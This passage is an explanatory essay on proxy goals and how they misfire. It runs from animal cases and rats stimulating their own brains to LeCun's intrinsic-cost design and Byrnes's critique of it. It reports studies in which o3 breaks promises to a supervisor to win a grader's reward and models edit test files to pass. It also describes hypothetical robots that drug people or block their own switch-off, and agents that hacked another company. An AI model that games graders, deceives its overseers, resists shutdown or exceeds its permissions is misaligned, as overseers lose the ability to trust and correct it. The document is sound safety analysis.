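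The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer failed to foresee will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a description of the training environment and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one. These are easy to provide for four types of terrain but much harder for a city. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's work easier by letting her write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining them.

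### Reward seeking in current models

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train large language models, often with an automatic grader that scores the model's work. Unlike a gridworld robot, a language model can form beliefs about the grader that rewards it and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

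It is hard to detect, because a model that tries to please the grader and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is how often a copy writes in that style, the basic measure is:

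R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For the main comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes near 0 or 100 per cent would still be visible.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set any two of those three against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

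The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the documents for the other copy described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
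|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it received any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They made it honest when it believed honesty would earn reward. Its leaders' wish for honesty had little effect on its own. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

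Models that have learned to cheat favour the grader more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that passed coding tests by editing the test files. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

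The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and released models also receive safety training. The measure is also imperfect, since a model the researchers trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this more to that model's training than to the measure, because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with. A fixed bias in the documents could not explain why later versions of o3 responded more strongly, because every version received the same documents.

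Newer models also show signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly do not pursue it, as their use of contraception shows. Training o3 on a grader's scores seems to have had almost the opposite result, a model that pursues the grader's approval. A language model can often work out what a grader is likely to check, whereas our ancestors could not observe fitness. This makes penalising bad behaviour, the usual remedy, less dependable. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader checks for broken promises.

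## LeCun's proposal for a hard-wired intrinsic cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposes an agent that would learn about the world largely by watching it. Its behaviour would come from objectives built into the machine, and unlike o3, it would have no outside grader. LeCun calls the paper a statement of his vision and says almost all of its ideas are older. Researchers have since built and tested some of the parts, mainly world models and planners.

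### How the agent chooses what to do

In LeCun's design, a household robot standing in the hall with a low battery would decide what to do in six steps.

1. Its perception module turns the readings from its cameras and other sensors, x, into a list of numbers that summarises the present state of the world: s[0] = Enc(x).
2. Its planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], such as rolling across the living room to the charger.
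3. Its world model predicts the state that would follow each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. Its cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up: F = Σ C(s[t]).
5. The planner changes the actions to reduce F, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has found a sequence with a low total.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks around and starts again.

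LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the planner can calculate how to adjust all the actions at once to lower the total cost, instead of having to change them at random. Researchers adjusted pixels in much the same way to make images that excited monkeys' neurons.

Planning this way takes time, so the agent would also train a faster module to copy the results. LeCun compares the two modes to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In the fast mode, the robot acts without first consulting its world model or its cost. A rule against hitting people would then protect them only to the extent that the fast module had learned to follow it.

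### Fixed terms and changeable weights

The cost has two parts, each a weighted sum:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which scores how bad a state is in itself. Each term ICᵢ is one drive, such as hunger, and uᵢ is the weight it gets. TC is the critic (the letters stand for "trainable cost"), which predicts the intrinsic cost that will follow later. The agent stores past states with their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns by reducing its error on them:

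‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

If the robot has often run out of power an hour after rolling past its charger, the critic will learn to give a high cost to rolling past the charger. It can do this without the world model having to simulate the whole hour.

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift or collapse. This makes sense, because an agent that could edit its own cost could set it to zero and stop acting.

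However, only the terms are fixed. Another module, the configurator, sets their weights so that the agent can concentrate on different goals at different times. Suppose the robot can reach its charger in three steps through a crowded room or in eight steps by going round. The hunger term adds 1 per step, and the crowded route scores 2 on a term for bumping into people. If bumping has a weight of 10, the short route costs 3 + 20 = 23 and the long one costs 8, so the robot goes round. If the configurator lowers the weight to 1 and leaves both terms unchanged, the short route costs 3 + 2 = 5 and the robot pushes through the crowd.

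The example also shows that a term in a sum discourages an action without ruling it out. Even with a weight of 10, the robot would push through the crowd if the way around it took 24 steps.

The terms also depend on a state that is partly learned. Their only input is s, the list of numbers that perception and the world model produce. If the third number stands for heat, a fixed term can penalise high values of it. But if the perception module keeps learning, the third number may come to stand for something else, and the same term will then penalise the wrong thing. Engineers could freeze the perception module too, but then the robot could not learn to perceive anything its designers had left out.

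### The drives LeCun suggests

LeCun lists drives that the intrinsic cost might include, but does not write formulas for them.

| Drive | What would raise or lower the cost |
|---|---|
| Pain | Higher when something presses too hard on the robot, or when heat, chemicals or electricity could damage it |
| Hunger | Higher when energy reserves are low or power use is excessive |
| Caution | Higher near fire or when holding dangerous tools |
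| Walking | Lower when a legged robot is standing up |
| Curiosity | Lower in new situations |
| Agency | Lower when the robot's actions have a visible effect |
| Company | Lower when the robot is with people, interacting with them or receiving praise |
| Empathy | Lower when people nearby are joyful, higher when they are in pain |

The drives that protect the robot would mostly be much easier to build than those that protect people. A battery meter measures charge, which is very nearly what the designer cares about. But no instrument measures joy, so the empathy term would have to rely on cues such as smiles, laughter and tone of voice.

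In 2025 LeCun added drives specifically for safety. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care for people even when it was much smarter than them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports LeCun's reply that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. He wanted AI that could act only to achieve the goals people gave it, within built-in guardrails. The main ones would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

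LeCun had also discussed submission in an earlier tweet, quoted by Futurism. He wrote that evolution gave people "hardwired drives for dominance or submission" and that leaders commonly manage staff who are smarter than they are.

If the guardrails are strict limits, as LeCun's wording in 2025 suggests, the planner would reject any plan in which it predicted a collision with a person, however long the detour. That would be an improvement on the weighted sum of 2022, but the robot would still need to recognise people. If its perception module represented a child in a cardboard box as just a box, the limit would not protect the child.

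LeCun also pointed out that parental instincts lead people and many other animals to look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. He meant this as encouragement, and a robot that was also kind to kittens would be welcome. But this is a substitution, in which a drive to look after one's own young responds to a different animal. An instinct for looking after people could similarly respond to things that aren't people, and a doll might satisfy it.

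### Does an objective survive unexpected conditions?

LeCun compares several ways to give an agent its behaviour. A designer can program an action for each situation, have the agent copy an expert, or have it infer an expert's goals. The designer can also write an objective and let the agent find actions that achieve it. LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming actions because it takes less work and is more robust. If unexpected conditions make one action useless, the agent can find another way to achieve its objective.

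LeCun is right that hard-wired actions fail when the environment changes. A robot programmed to roll forward six metres and turn left will hit a chair that someone has moved into its path, while a robot given the goal of reaching its charger can go round it. The greylag goose has the same problem as the first robot, because it continues the movement of rolling an egg even after the egg is gone.

But the objective does not adapt. If someone replaces the charger with a faulty one that makes the battery meter read full without charging the battery, the robot will skilfully navigate to the faulty charger. The planner can correct a bad route because that route has a high cost, but it has no way to detect that the cost function itself is wrong. LeCun argues that objectives reduce how much the designer has to build in, which helps because built-in assumptions tend to be brittle. But the intrinsic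 cost is itself a set of built-in assumptions, and by design the agent can never revise them.

Better planning can make this worse. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that people use their mental models to plan in situations they have never faced, and that AI with a world model could do the same. An agent that handles new situations well will enter more of them, including many that its intrinsic cost was not designed for. In the work on inverse reward design, the robot that drove over lava could plan its route, but its reward did not account for lava.

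Even so, programmed behaviour is not the better choice. A robot with a fixed list of actions would fail far more often, though its failures would usually be more mundane, such as stopping in front of a chair.

### A reward for nearby joy

The empathy term is a good test of LeCun's proposal because it is one of the few drives on his list that directly concern human welfare. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who published a detailed critique of the design in 2023, tried to work out how to build the empathy term.

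Byrnes imagines a robot that moves about at random while its cameras record. People then rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with humans, whether it is interacting with them, whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain, and whether anyone is praising the robot. Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes says this is a guess at what LeCun means and invites LeCun to publish something more exact.

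In this example, the cost term is minus the rating for joy alone, so more joy means a lower cost. The robot's planner evaluates four plans for the evening. The ratings are invented.

| Plan | What the network detects | Predicted rating | Kind of misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a family cook dinner | Real people who smile now and then | 5 | None |
| Play a film of smiling faces | Constant smiles, with nobody there | 8 | Substitution |
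| Keep patients on a morphine drip | Real people in constant bliss | 9 | Broken link |
| Edit the film until the rating stops rising | Textures that no face has | 10 | Exaggeration and substitution |

The planner chooses the edited film because it has the lowest cost. If the robot has no editing software, it chooses the morphine. Helping with dinner comes last, although it is the only plan the designers would have wanted.

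The film causes the network to misjudge whether anyone is happy. The patients on the drip may really feel bliss, in which case the network detects their joy correctly, but joy normally goes with a life that is going well, and theirs is not. A perfect detector of joy would therefore solve the problem with the film but not the one with the drip. In Byrnes's own version, the robot straps people into beds and drugs them until they thank it for keeping the drip running. This would earn the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, with no penalty for pain.

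Designers who read this table could add low-rated examples of films and drugged patients to the training video. The robot would then probably avoid both, but its planner would turn to something else that nobody had thought to rate.

Byrnes does not claim that such a robot would immediately start buying morphine, and he compares it to his own lack of interest in heroin. Someone who has never taken a drug has not learned to crave it, and a critic trained on ordinary evenings would not have learned to value a morphine drip either. But LeCun's agent may be more vulnerable than a person, because its intrinsic cost can score imagined states as well as real ones, whereas people can imagine taking heroin without feeling its effects. The robot could therefore find the drip attractive before trying one. That would depend on how detailed its predictions were. An abstract prediction might leave out the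 odd textures in an edited film, in which case the robot would have to come across them by experimenting.

Once the robot had tried the film, the critic would also assign a low cost to whatever came before it, such as charging the projector. It might do the same for locking the door against people who would switch the projector off.

### Two generalisation problems

Byrnes's technical objection is that the design requires two learned components to be right about things unlike anything in their training.

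If the network inside the intrinsic cost is trained on video of a laboratory and a few living rooms, its output for scenes in a hospital ward or an edited film is unpredictable. The critic has a similar problem with new plans, because it learns from the costs that followed past states. An AI able to invent new technology could consider plans that would change the world in unprecedented ways.

Every learned system makes some errors like these. Byrnes thinks they are especially serious here because the planner searches for plans with low predicted costs, and a plan's predicted cost can be low because of an error. The planner can exploit such an error without detecting it.

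Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, and the critic's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the plan with the best estimate. With 10 plans, the chosen plan will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 plans, it will look about 3.2 points better, and with a million, about 4.9 points.

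Searching harder can still be worthwhile. If the plans also differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best of 1,000 plans looks about 4.6 points better than average and is actually about 2.3 points better. This result depends on errors that follow a bell curve and are no larger than the real differences. If a few strange plans have enormous errors, a thorough search will find them, and the winner may be no better than average or much worse. So Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that can consider very strange plans, and fairly weak for a robot that chooses between routes to a charger.

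### What the cost module reads

One commenter objected that Byrnes had misidentified the input to the intrinsic cost. The input would be the internal state that perception and the world model produce, not raw video, and this complicates some of his examples.

Byrnes replied that he had left this out for simplicity, and that both generalisation problems remain, though the one inside the intrinsic cost might become less severe. He also thought labelling would become harder. People can rate a video frame, but an internal state includes how the AI is thinking about what it sees. If someone feels physically well but is deeply unhappy, the rating should be good when the AI is attending to the person's body and bad when it is attending to their mind. Raters would have to work out which from a long list of numbers. Byrnes was also puzzled about how a fixed module could read variables that keep changing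 as the AI learns.

The objection does help with the film. A good world model has to represent a film of a person differently from a person, because only the person will move out of the way. If the cost has access to that difference, and its training included films, it need not treat the two alike. The objection does not help with the drugged patients, because a good world model would correctly represent them as people feeling bliss.

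Another commenter suggested starting with a network trained to predict video, which would already have learned a lot about people, and then training a small classifier on a modest number of labelled feelings. Byrnes agreed that this was sensible and said he had assumed something like it. Better training would reduce the errors, but the designers would still have to decide which feelings to reward.

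People have innate drives and are often kind, and Byrnes takes this seriously as possible evidence that a solution exists. He guesses that the innate part of human motivation would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but he says that nobody knows what those lines are. They might also work only in someone who grows up with a human body in a human community.

### Hunger and the pursuit of power

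Some of the drives on LeCun's list could cause trouble even if they worked as intended. Byrnes gives hunger, pain and curiosity as examples. A robot that wants a full battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to charm them into doing so, and a stronger reason to find a way to recharge without asking. A robot that wants to avoid pain has a reason to stop people from being able to hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to secure a supply of interesting things to do.

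AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals can benefit from the same means, such as staying switched on, having resources and keeping their goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

LeCun could remove hunger, pain and curiosity from the list of hard-wired drives. Byrnes answers that an AI may need curiosity to learn much, and that useful goals have the same side effect, since an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from money, computers and not being switched off. Treating the machines well may not be enough to make them good colleagues. Most people are good colleagues even though they feel hunger and pain, but they also have drives towards kindness and fairness. Byrnes points to sociopaths, who feel hunger and pain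 but do not reliably return kindness.

How far the agent goes to satisfy a drive like hunger would depend on how far ahead it plans. A robot that plans two minutes ahead will roll to the charger without considering who controls the electricity supply. The critic weakens the protection of a short horizon, because it estimates costs beyond the end of the plan. The agent's behavior would also depend on how the drives are weighted. A drive to submit to people could outweigh hunger, and LeCun clearly intends something like this. Byrnes complains that nobody has given a reason to expect the cooperative drives to outweigh the others, or shown how to build them.

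Byrnes and LeCun therefore disagree about priorities at least as much as about engineering. In his paper, LeCun treats the intrinsic cost as one of many parts for later research to fill in. Byrnes compares this to designing a new intelligent species and leaving its attitude to humans for later. He thinks work on the rest of the design should stop until someone has solved the problem of the intrinsic cost. His argument assumes that LeCun's design leads to AI much more capable than a household robot, and it would persuade few people who doubt that.

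### Planners that exploit world models

Planners have already exploited errors in learned models in experiments, including one that LeCun helped to carry out. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a world model trained on recordings of expert behaviour. The planner was given an image of a goal and had to find actions that would make the final state match it. Its cost function was the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal.

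The researchers compared two planners. The gradient-based one calculates how to adjust each action, as LeCun proposed in 2022. The other, the cross-entropy method, tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the best, tries new sequences similar to those, and repeats. To see whether the plans really worked, the researchers ran them in a simulator and measured what they called the model-simulator gap:

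Δ = (real distance from the goal) − (distance predicted by the world model)

If the model predicts that a plan will end 0.1 from the goal and it really ends 0.9 away, the gap is 0.8.

On 50 maze problems, the gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the real distance did not fall with it, so the gap between them grew during planning. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that following gradients leads the planner into states absent from the model's training data, where its predictions are poor. When they trained the model on deliberately disturbed examples, the gradient-based planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

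Random sampling does not always avoid the problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports tests of the cross-entropy method on 148 problems in which an agent has to get past a wall. The method's final plans succeeded 39 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent of them were adversarial, meaning that they exploited the model's errors. With an added check on the plans, success rose to 76 per cent and adversarial plans fell to 10 per cent. MPPI, a similar sampling planner, produced a plan that reached the goal according to the model, but the real path never went through the door.

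Much of the problem came from the training data, which labelled the agent's position inaccurately. The people who released the model had missed this error, and the planner's behaviour exposed it. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected labels, 82 to 85 per cent of plans succeeded and only 3 to 5 per cent were adversarial, even without the check.

Some plans fail because of poor search rather than exploitation. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that a success rate measures the model and the planner together. If another planner with the same model, cost and computing budget would have succeeded, the failure was a search error, because the original planner missed a good plan that could have been identified using the model. A fair estimate of exploitation has to leave these failures out.

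According to *Skill-JEPA* (2026), a world model's accuracy on the states that the planner reaches predicts whether planning will succeed, but its accuracy on its training data does not. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares over-optimistic predictions to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Over-optimistic predictions, however, arise without anyone trying to fool the model.

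These experiments support Byrnes's general point that search finds errors, but the errors were in the world model, while his two problems concern the cost module. An agent with a wrong world model fails to reach its goal, sees that it has failed, and can plan again or correct the model. If the cost is wrong instead, the agent gets exactly what it predicted. For example, the robot plays the film and the joy term gives a high rating. Errors in the cost may be rarer than errors in prediction, because there is less to learn, but the agent has no way to notice them by itself.

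### A fixed controller shaped by simulated evolution

In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik wrote in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that artificial agents of this general kind, which rely on proxy signals, "may face analogous vulnerabilities" to those that lead animals into addiction or self-harm. They call this risk alignment hacking, and cite Tooby and Cosmides on its origin in animals.

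The concession is one short paragraph in a list of ethical issues, but it is notable because LeCun presented built-in objectives as the robust option in his 2022 argument.

The paper proposes an agent with three parts. System A learns by observation, much as the world model does. System B learns by acting. System M switches between them and decides what they attend to, when they learn, and what internal rewards they get. Dupoux and colleagues propose to hard-wire the core of System M, so it stays the same throughout the agent's life.

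System M would respond to three types of signal. Some come from the agent's learning, such as prediction error, and some from its body, such as pain or low energy. Others come from built-in detectors for important things in its surroundings, which in animals include heights, a direct gaze and objects that loom suddenly. Dupoux and colleagues note that most such signals are simple to compute. The human preference for faces, for example, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

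Because these detectors are simple, they are easier to evolve but also easier to fool. A dark T on a white card can stand in for a face, roughly as a painted stick can stand in for a gull's bill.

Engineers would not write System M by hand. A simulated version of evolution would produce it:

φ(next) = arg min L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

φ is the agent's equivalent of a genome. It determines System M and the starting states of the other two systems, A₀ and B₀. A_K and B_K are the states of those two systems at the end of the agent's life. L is a score for the whole life, and lower is better. The computer creates agents, lets each one learn in a simulated world, scores it, and adjusts φ to improve the next generation. The researchers would write only L and the simulated worlds.

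Singh, Lewis and Barto's small grid experiments suggest that such a search can find useful drives that no designer would have thought of. The search would also widen each drive's design range by testing it in far more situations than an engineer could imagine.

However, someone still has to write L, and L will be a proxy for what people want. If it rewards agents for making simulated people smile, evolution will favour agents that are good at producing simulated smiles. Even a perfect L would not guarantee agents that pursued it, just as selection for fitness did not produce people who pursue fitness. Agents would acquire whatever drives correlated with high scores in the simulated worlds and keep those drives after leaving them.

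The outer search may be impractical because an agent's entire life supplies only one data point. The method would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it, which is in tension with LeCun's earlier view that nobody should be able to modify the intrinsic cost from outside.

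### LeCun on rogue agents

LeCun is still not worried about AI that acts against people's wishes. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents, and he called them entirely preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

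LeCun was talking about agents built on language models, which he has long considered a poor route to intelligence, so the incidents are not evidence about his own design. His explanation may be incomplete, but it is plausible, since a sound sandbox would have kept the agents in.

But critics of hand-written objectives expect agents to cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. The request was an incomplete version of what the person wanted, and it left out something that mattered, such as not breaking into another company. If LeCun's description is right, the agents were not rebelling, and neither is a robot that plays films of smiling faces all evening. Better sandboxes would limit the damage from agents that work on computers, but they would help less with a household robot, which has to work near the people it might hurt.

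## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

The cases differ in who or what separated the cue from what it used to stand for, how much harm followed and what corrected the problem. The table adds a case, rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

| Case | Cue | What it stood for | Kind of misfire | Who or what searched | Harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
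| Gull chick and painted rod | Contrast, redness, thinness | A parent with food | Exaggeration and substitution | Researchers | Wasted pecks | Experience with real parents |
| Mayfly and asphalt | Horizontally polarised light | Water | Exaggeration and substitution | Nobody | The eggs die | Better-placed lamps, near bridges |
| Diet drinks | Sweetness | Energy | Substitution | Food companies | Little, as far as trials show | Gut signals, in part |
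| Dense, soft food | Volume and chewing | Calories eaten | Reverse of substitution | Food companies | Overeating | New recipes, appetite drugs |
| Pornography | Sights and sounds of sex | A willing partner | Substitution | Producers and viewers | Uncertain | Boredom, in part |
| Contraception | Sex | Children | Broken link | People who wanted fewer children | None to most couples, but fewer descendants | Selection, weakly |
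| Curious agent and television | Surprise | Something to learn | Substitution | The agent | Exploration stalls | A reward for progress |
| Robot with a joy term (imagined) | Signs of joy | People's welfare | All three | The planner | Neglected or drugged people | None from inside |
| Rat and lever | None, since current triggers the signal | Food, sex and other benefits | Substitution | Researchers, then the rat | Exhaustion, sometimes starvation | Switching off the current |

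More searching does not always mean more harm. Nobody designed asphalt to attract mayflies, yet it kills all the eggs they lay on it. Diet drinks, which companies have worked hard to develop, seem to do little harm. Corrections come mostly from outside the animal or agent, although gull chicks adjust their pecking themselves.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

A painted stick can only affect a chick through its eyes, but an electrode can trigger the reward signal directly, without any cue. The psychologist James Olds discovered this at McGill University in Montreal in 1953, while giving brief shocks to the brain of a rat in an open arena. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

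In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats press a lever to send current through an electrode in their brains. The lever worked for three hours and then stopped working for half an hour, and the researchers compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing it. They described the reward's control over rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

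*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives figures from later experiments. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, rats often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave them painful shocks to reach another pedal, and tolerated far stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. Other researchers later gave rats a limited time each day for both food and stimulation, and some chose stimulation and starved.

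However, the effect depends on where the electrode is. Of 76 electrodes in one early experiment, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it and the rest did neither. Some rats also seemed to get enough of it. One with an electrode in its forebrain pressed for the current 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for an hour or the whole day.

Rats also don't always want as much current as they can get. In the experiment shown in *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two levers both stimulated the brain, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Two rats switched between the levers for hours, keeping the current within fairly narrow bounds. A stronger current may also have reached nearby cells with the opposite effect, as Olds thought had happened in some of his own rats.

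Olds concluded that the current excites cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex, so the rats' drives worked as usual but with a false input. LeCun proposes an immutable cost function, which would stop a robot from rewriting its hunger term, but the robot could still connect a small voltage source to its battery meter. A rat would need a surgeon to do anything similar, while a robot that understood its own wiring might be able to do it alone with simple tools.

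### A worked example

Suppose an animal has a drive that scores food by its sweetness, x, and always chooses the food with the highest score. The true value of the food to the animal is:

V(x) = x, if x is 10 or less

V(x) = x − 0.1(x − 10)², if x is more than 10

If the sweetest food available has a sweetness of 10, the animal chooses it and gets a value of 10. If foods go up to 30, the animal chooses the one at 30 and gets 30 − 0.1 × 20², or −10, which is worse than eating nothing.

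When x is below 10, the drive's score and the true value are identical, so no amount of testing in that range would reveal a difference. Tests slightly above 10 might even be reassuring, because the true value keeps rising until x reaches 15, where it is 12.5. It then falls, and drops below zero when x is about 26.

How sweet a food the animal finds depends on how many foods it can examine. Suppose sweetness follows an exponential distribution with an average of 3, so that sweeter foods are rarer.

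| Foods examined | Average sweetness of the sweetest | True value of a food that sweet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 29.4 | −8.1 |

The drive is the same in every row. An animal that examines 100 foods does better than one that examines ten, but one that examines 10,000 usually harms itself. Only about one food in 6,200 is sweet enough to be harmful, so a researcher who tested 1,000 foods at random would have an 85 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones. An animal that examined 10,000 would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one, and its drive would then make it choose a harmful one.

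### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, based on an earlier list by Garrabrant. A basketball team that judges players by height could run into all four.

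- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. The tallest candidates will be good on average, but not as good as their height suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. Thick soles make players taller but no better.
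- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A player might lie about his height.

The sweetness example is a case of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as the optimiser gets stronger. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. In a change of regime, the proxy was correct in that range, but a different relationship applies outside it. Someone who had only seen foods with a sweetness below 10 could not tell which of the two to expect.

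Exaggeration is usually extremal Goodhart. Substitution is closer to causal Goodhart, and pressing the lever is an especially pure case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing a pupil's grades. Contraception, which breaks a link, fits none of the types well, because the sex is real and need not be extreme. Goodhart's law is therefore a better guide to exaggeration and substitution than to broken links.

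Whether a stronger search does harm also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which more optimisation is harmful, as opposed to the weak regime, in which it is useless but not harmful.

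Byrnes's worry about strange plans depends on something like the strong regime, because a few films or drugs could produce enormous errors. Nobody has measured the errors in a household robot's cost function, so we do not know which regime it would be in.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete goal eventually does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot has to take them from the attributes its goal leaves out to keep improving the ones it includes.

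One of their examples is a system that recommends videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but they reward only the first two. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. With some invented starting values, the system might go through these stages:

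| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The rewarded part rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1. The total rises at first and ends below where it started.

Here the damage stops because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. The theorem covers cases in which they can fall much further. It states that the person's utility will eventually drop below any level one cares to name, if all of these conditions hold:

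- The goal leaves out at least one attribute that the person cares about, and the robot always prefers more of the attributes it includes.
- Gaining more of one attribute eventually costs so much of the others that it is no longer worthwhile.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The goal stays fixed, and the robot pursues it as far as physically possible.

LeCun's intrinsic cost would stay fixed, and it would surely omit something. The theorem's last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. A household robot with a small battery would run out of power long before it had used up everything its cost omits. The animal cases also fit the theorem only loosely, because neither a mayfly on a road nor a gull chick is diverting resources from one good thing to another. Lehman's simulation fits better, because time spent on attractive but unsatisfying cells left less time for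 other needs.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not actions, and they ask how much information about people's preferences the objective would need to contain to be safe. In a simple version where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the answer is at least:

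(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))] bits

Here p is the chance that any particular outcome is attainable, b is the share of attainable outcomes that are safe, and v is how often the agent has to reach a safe one. The first factor is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to describe many alternatives.

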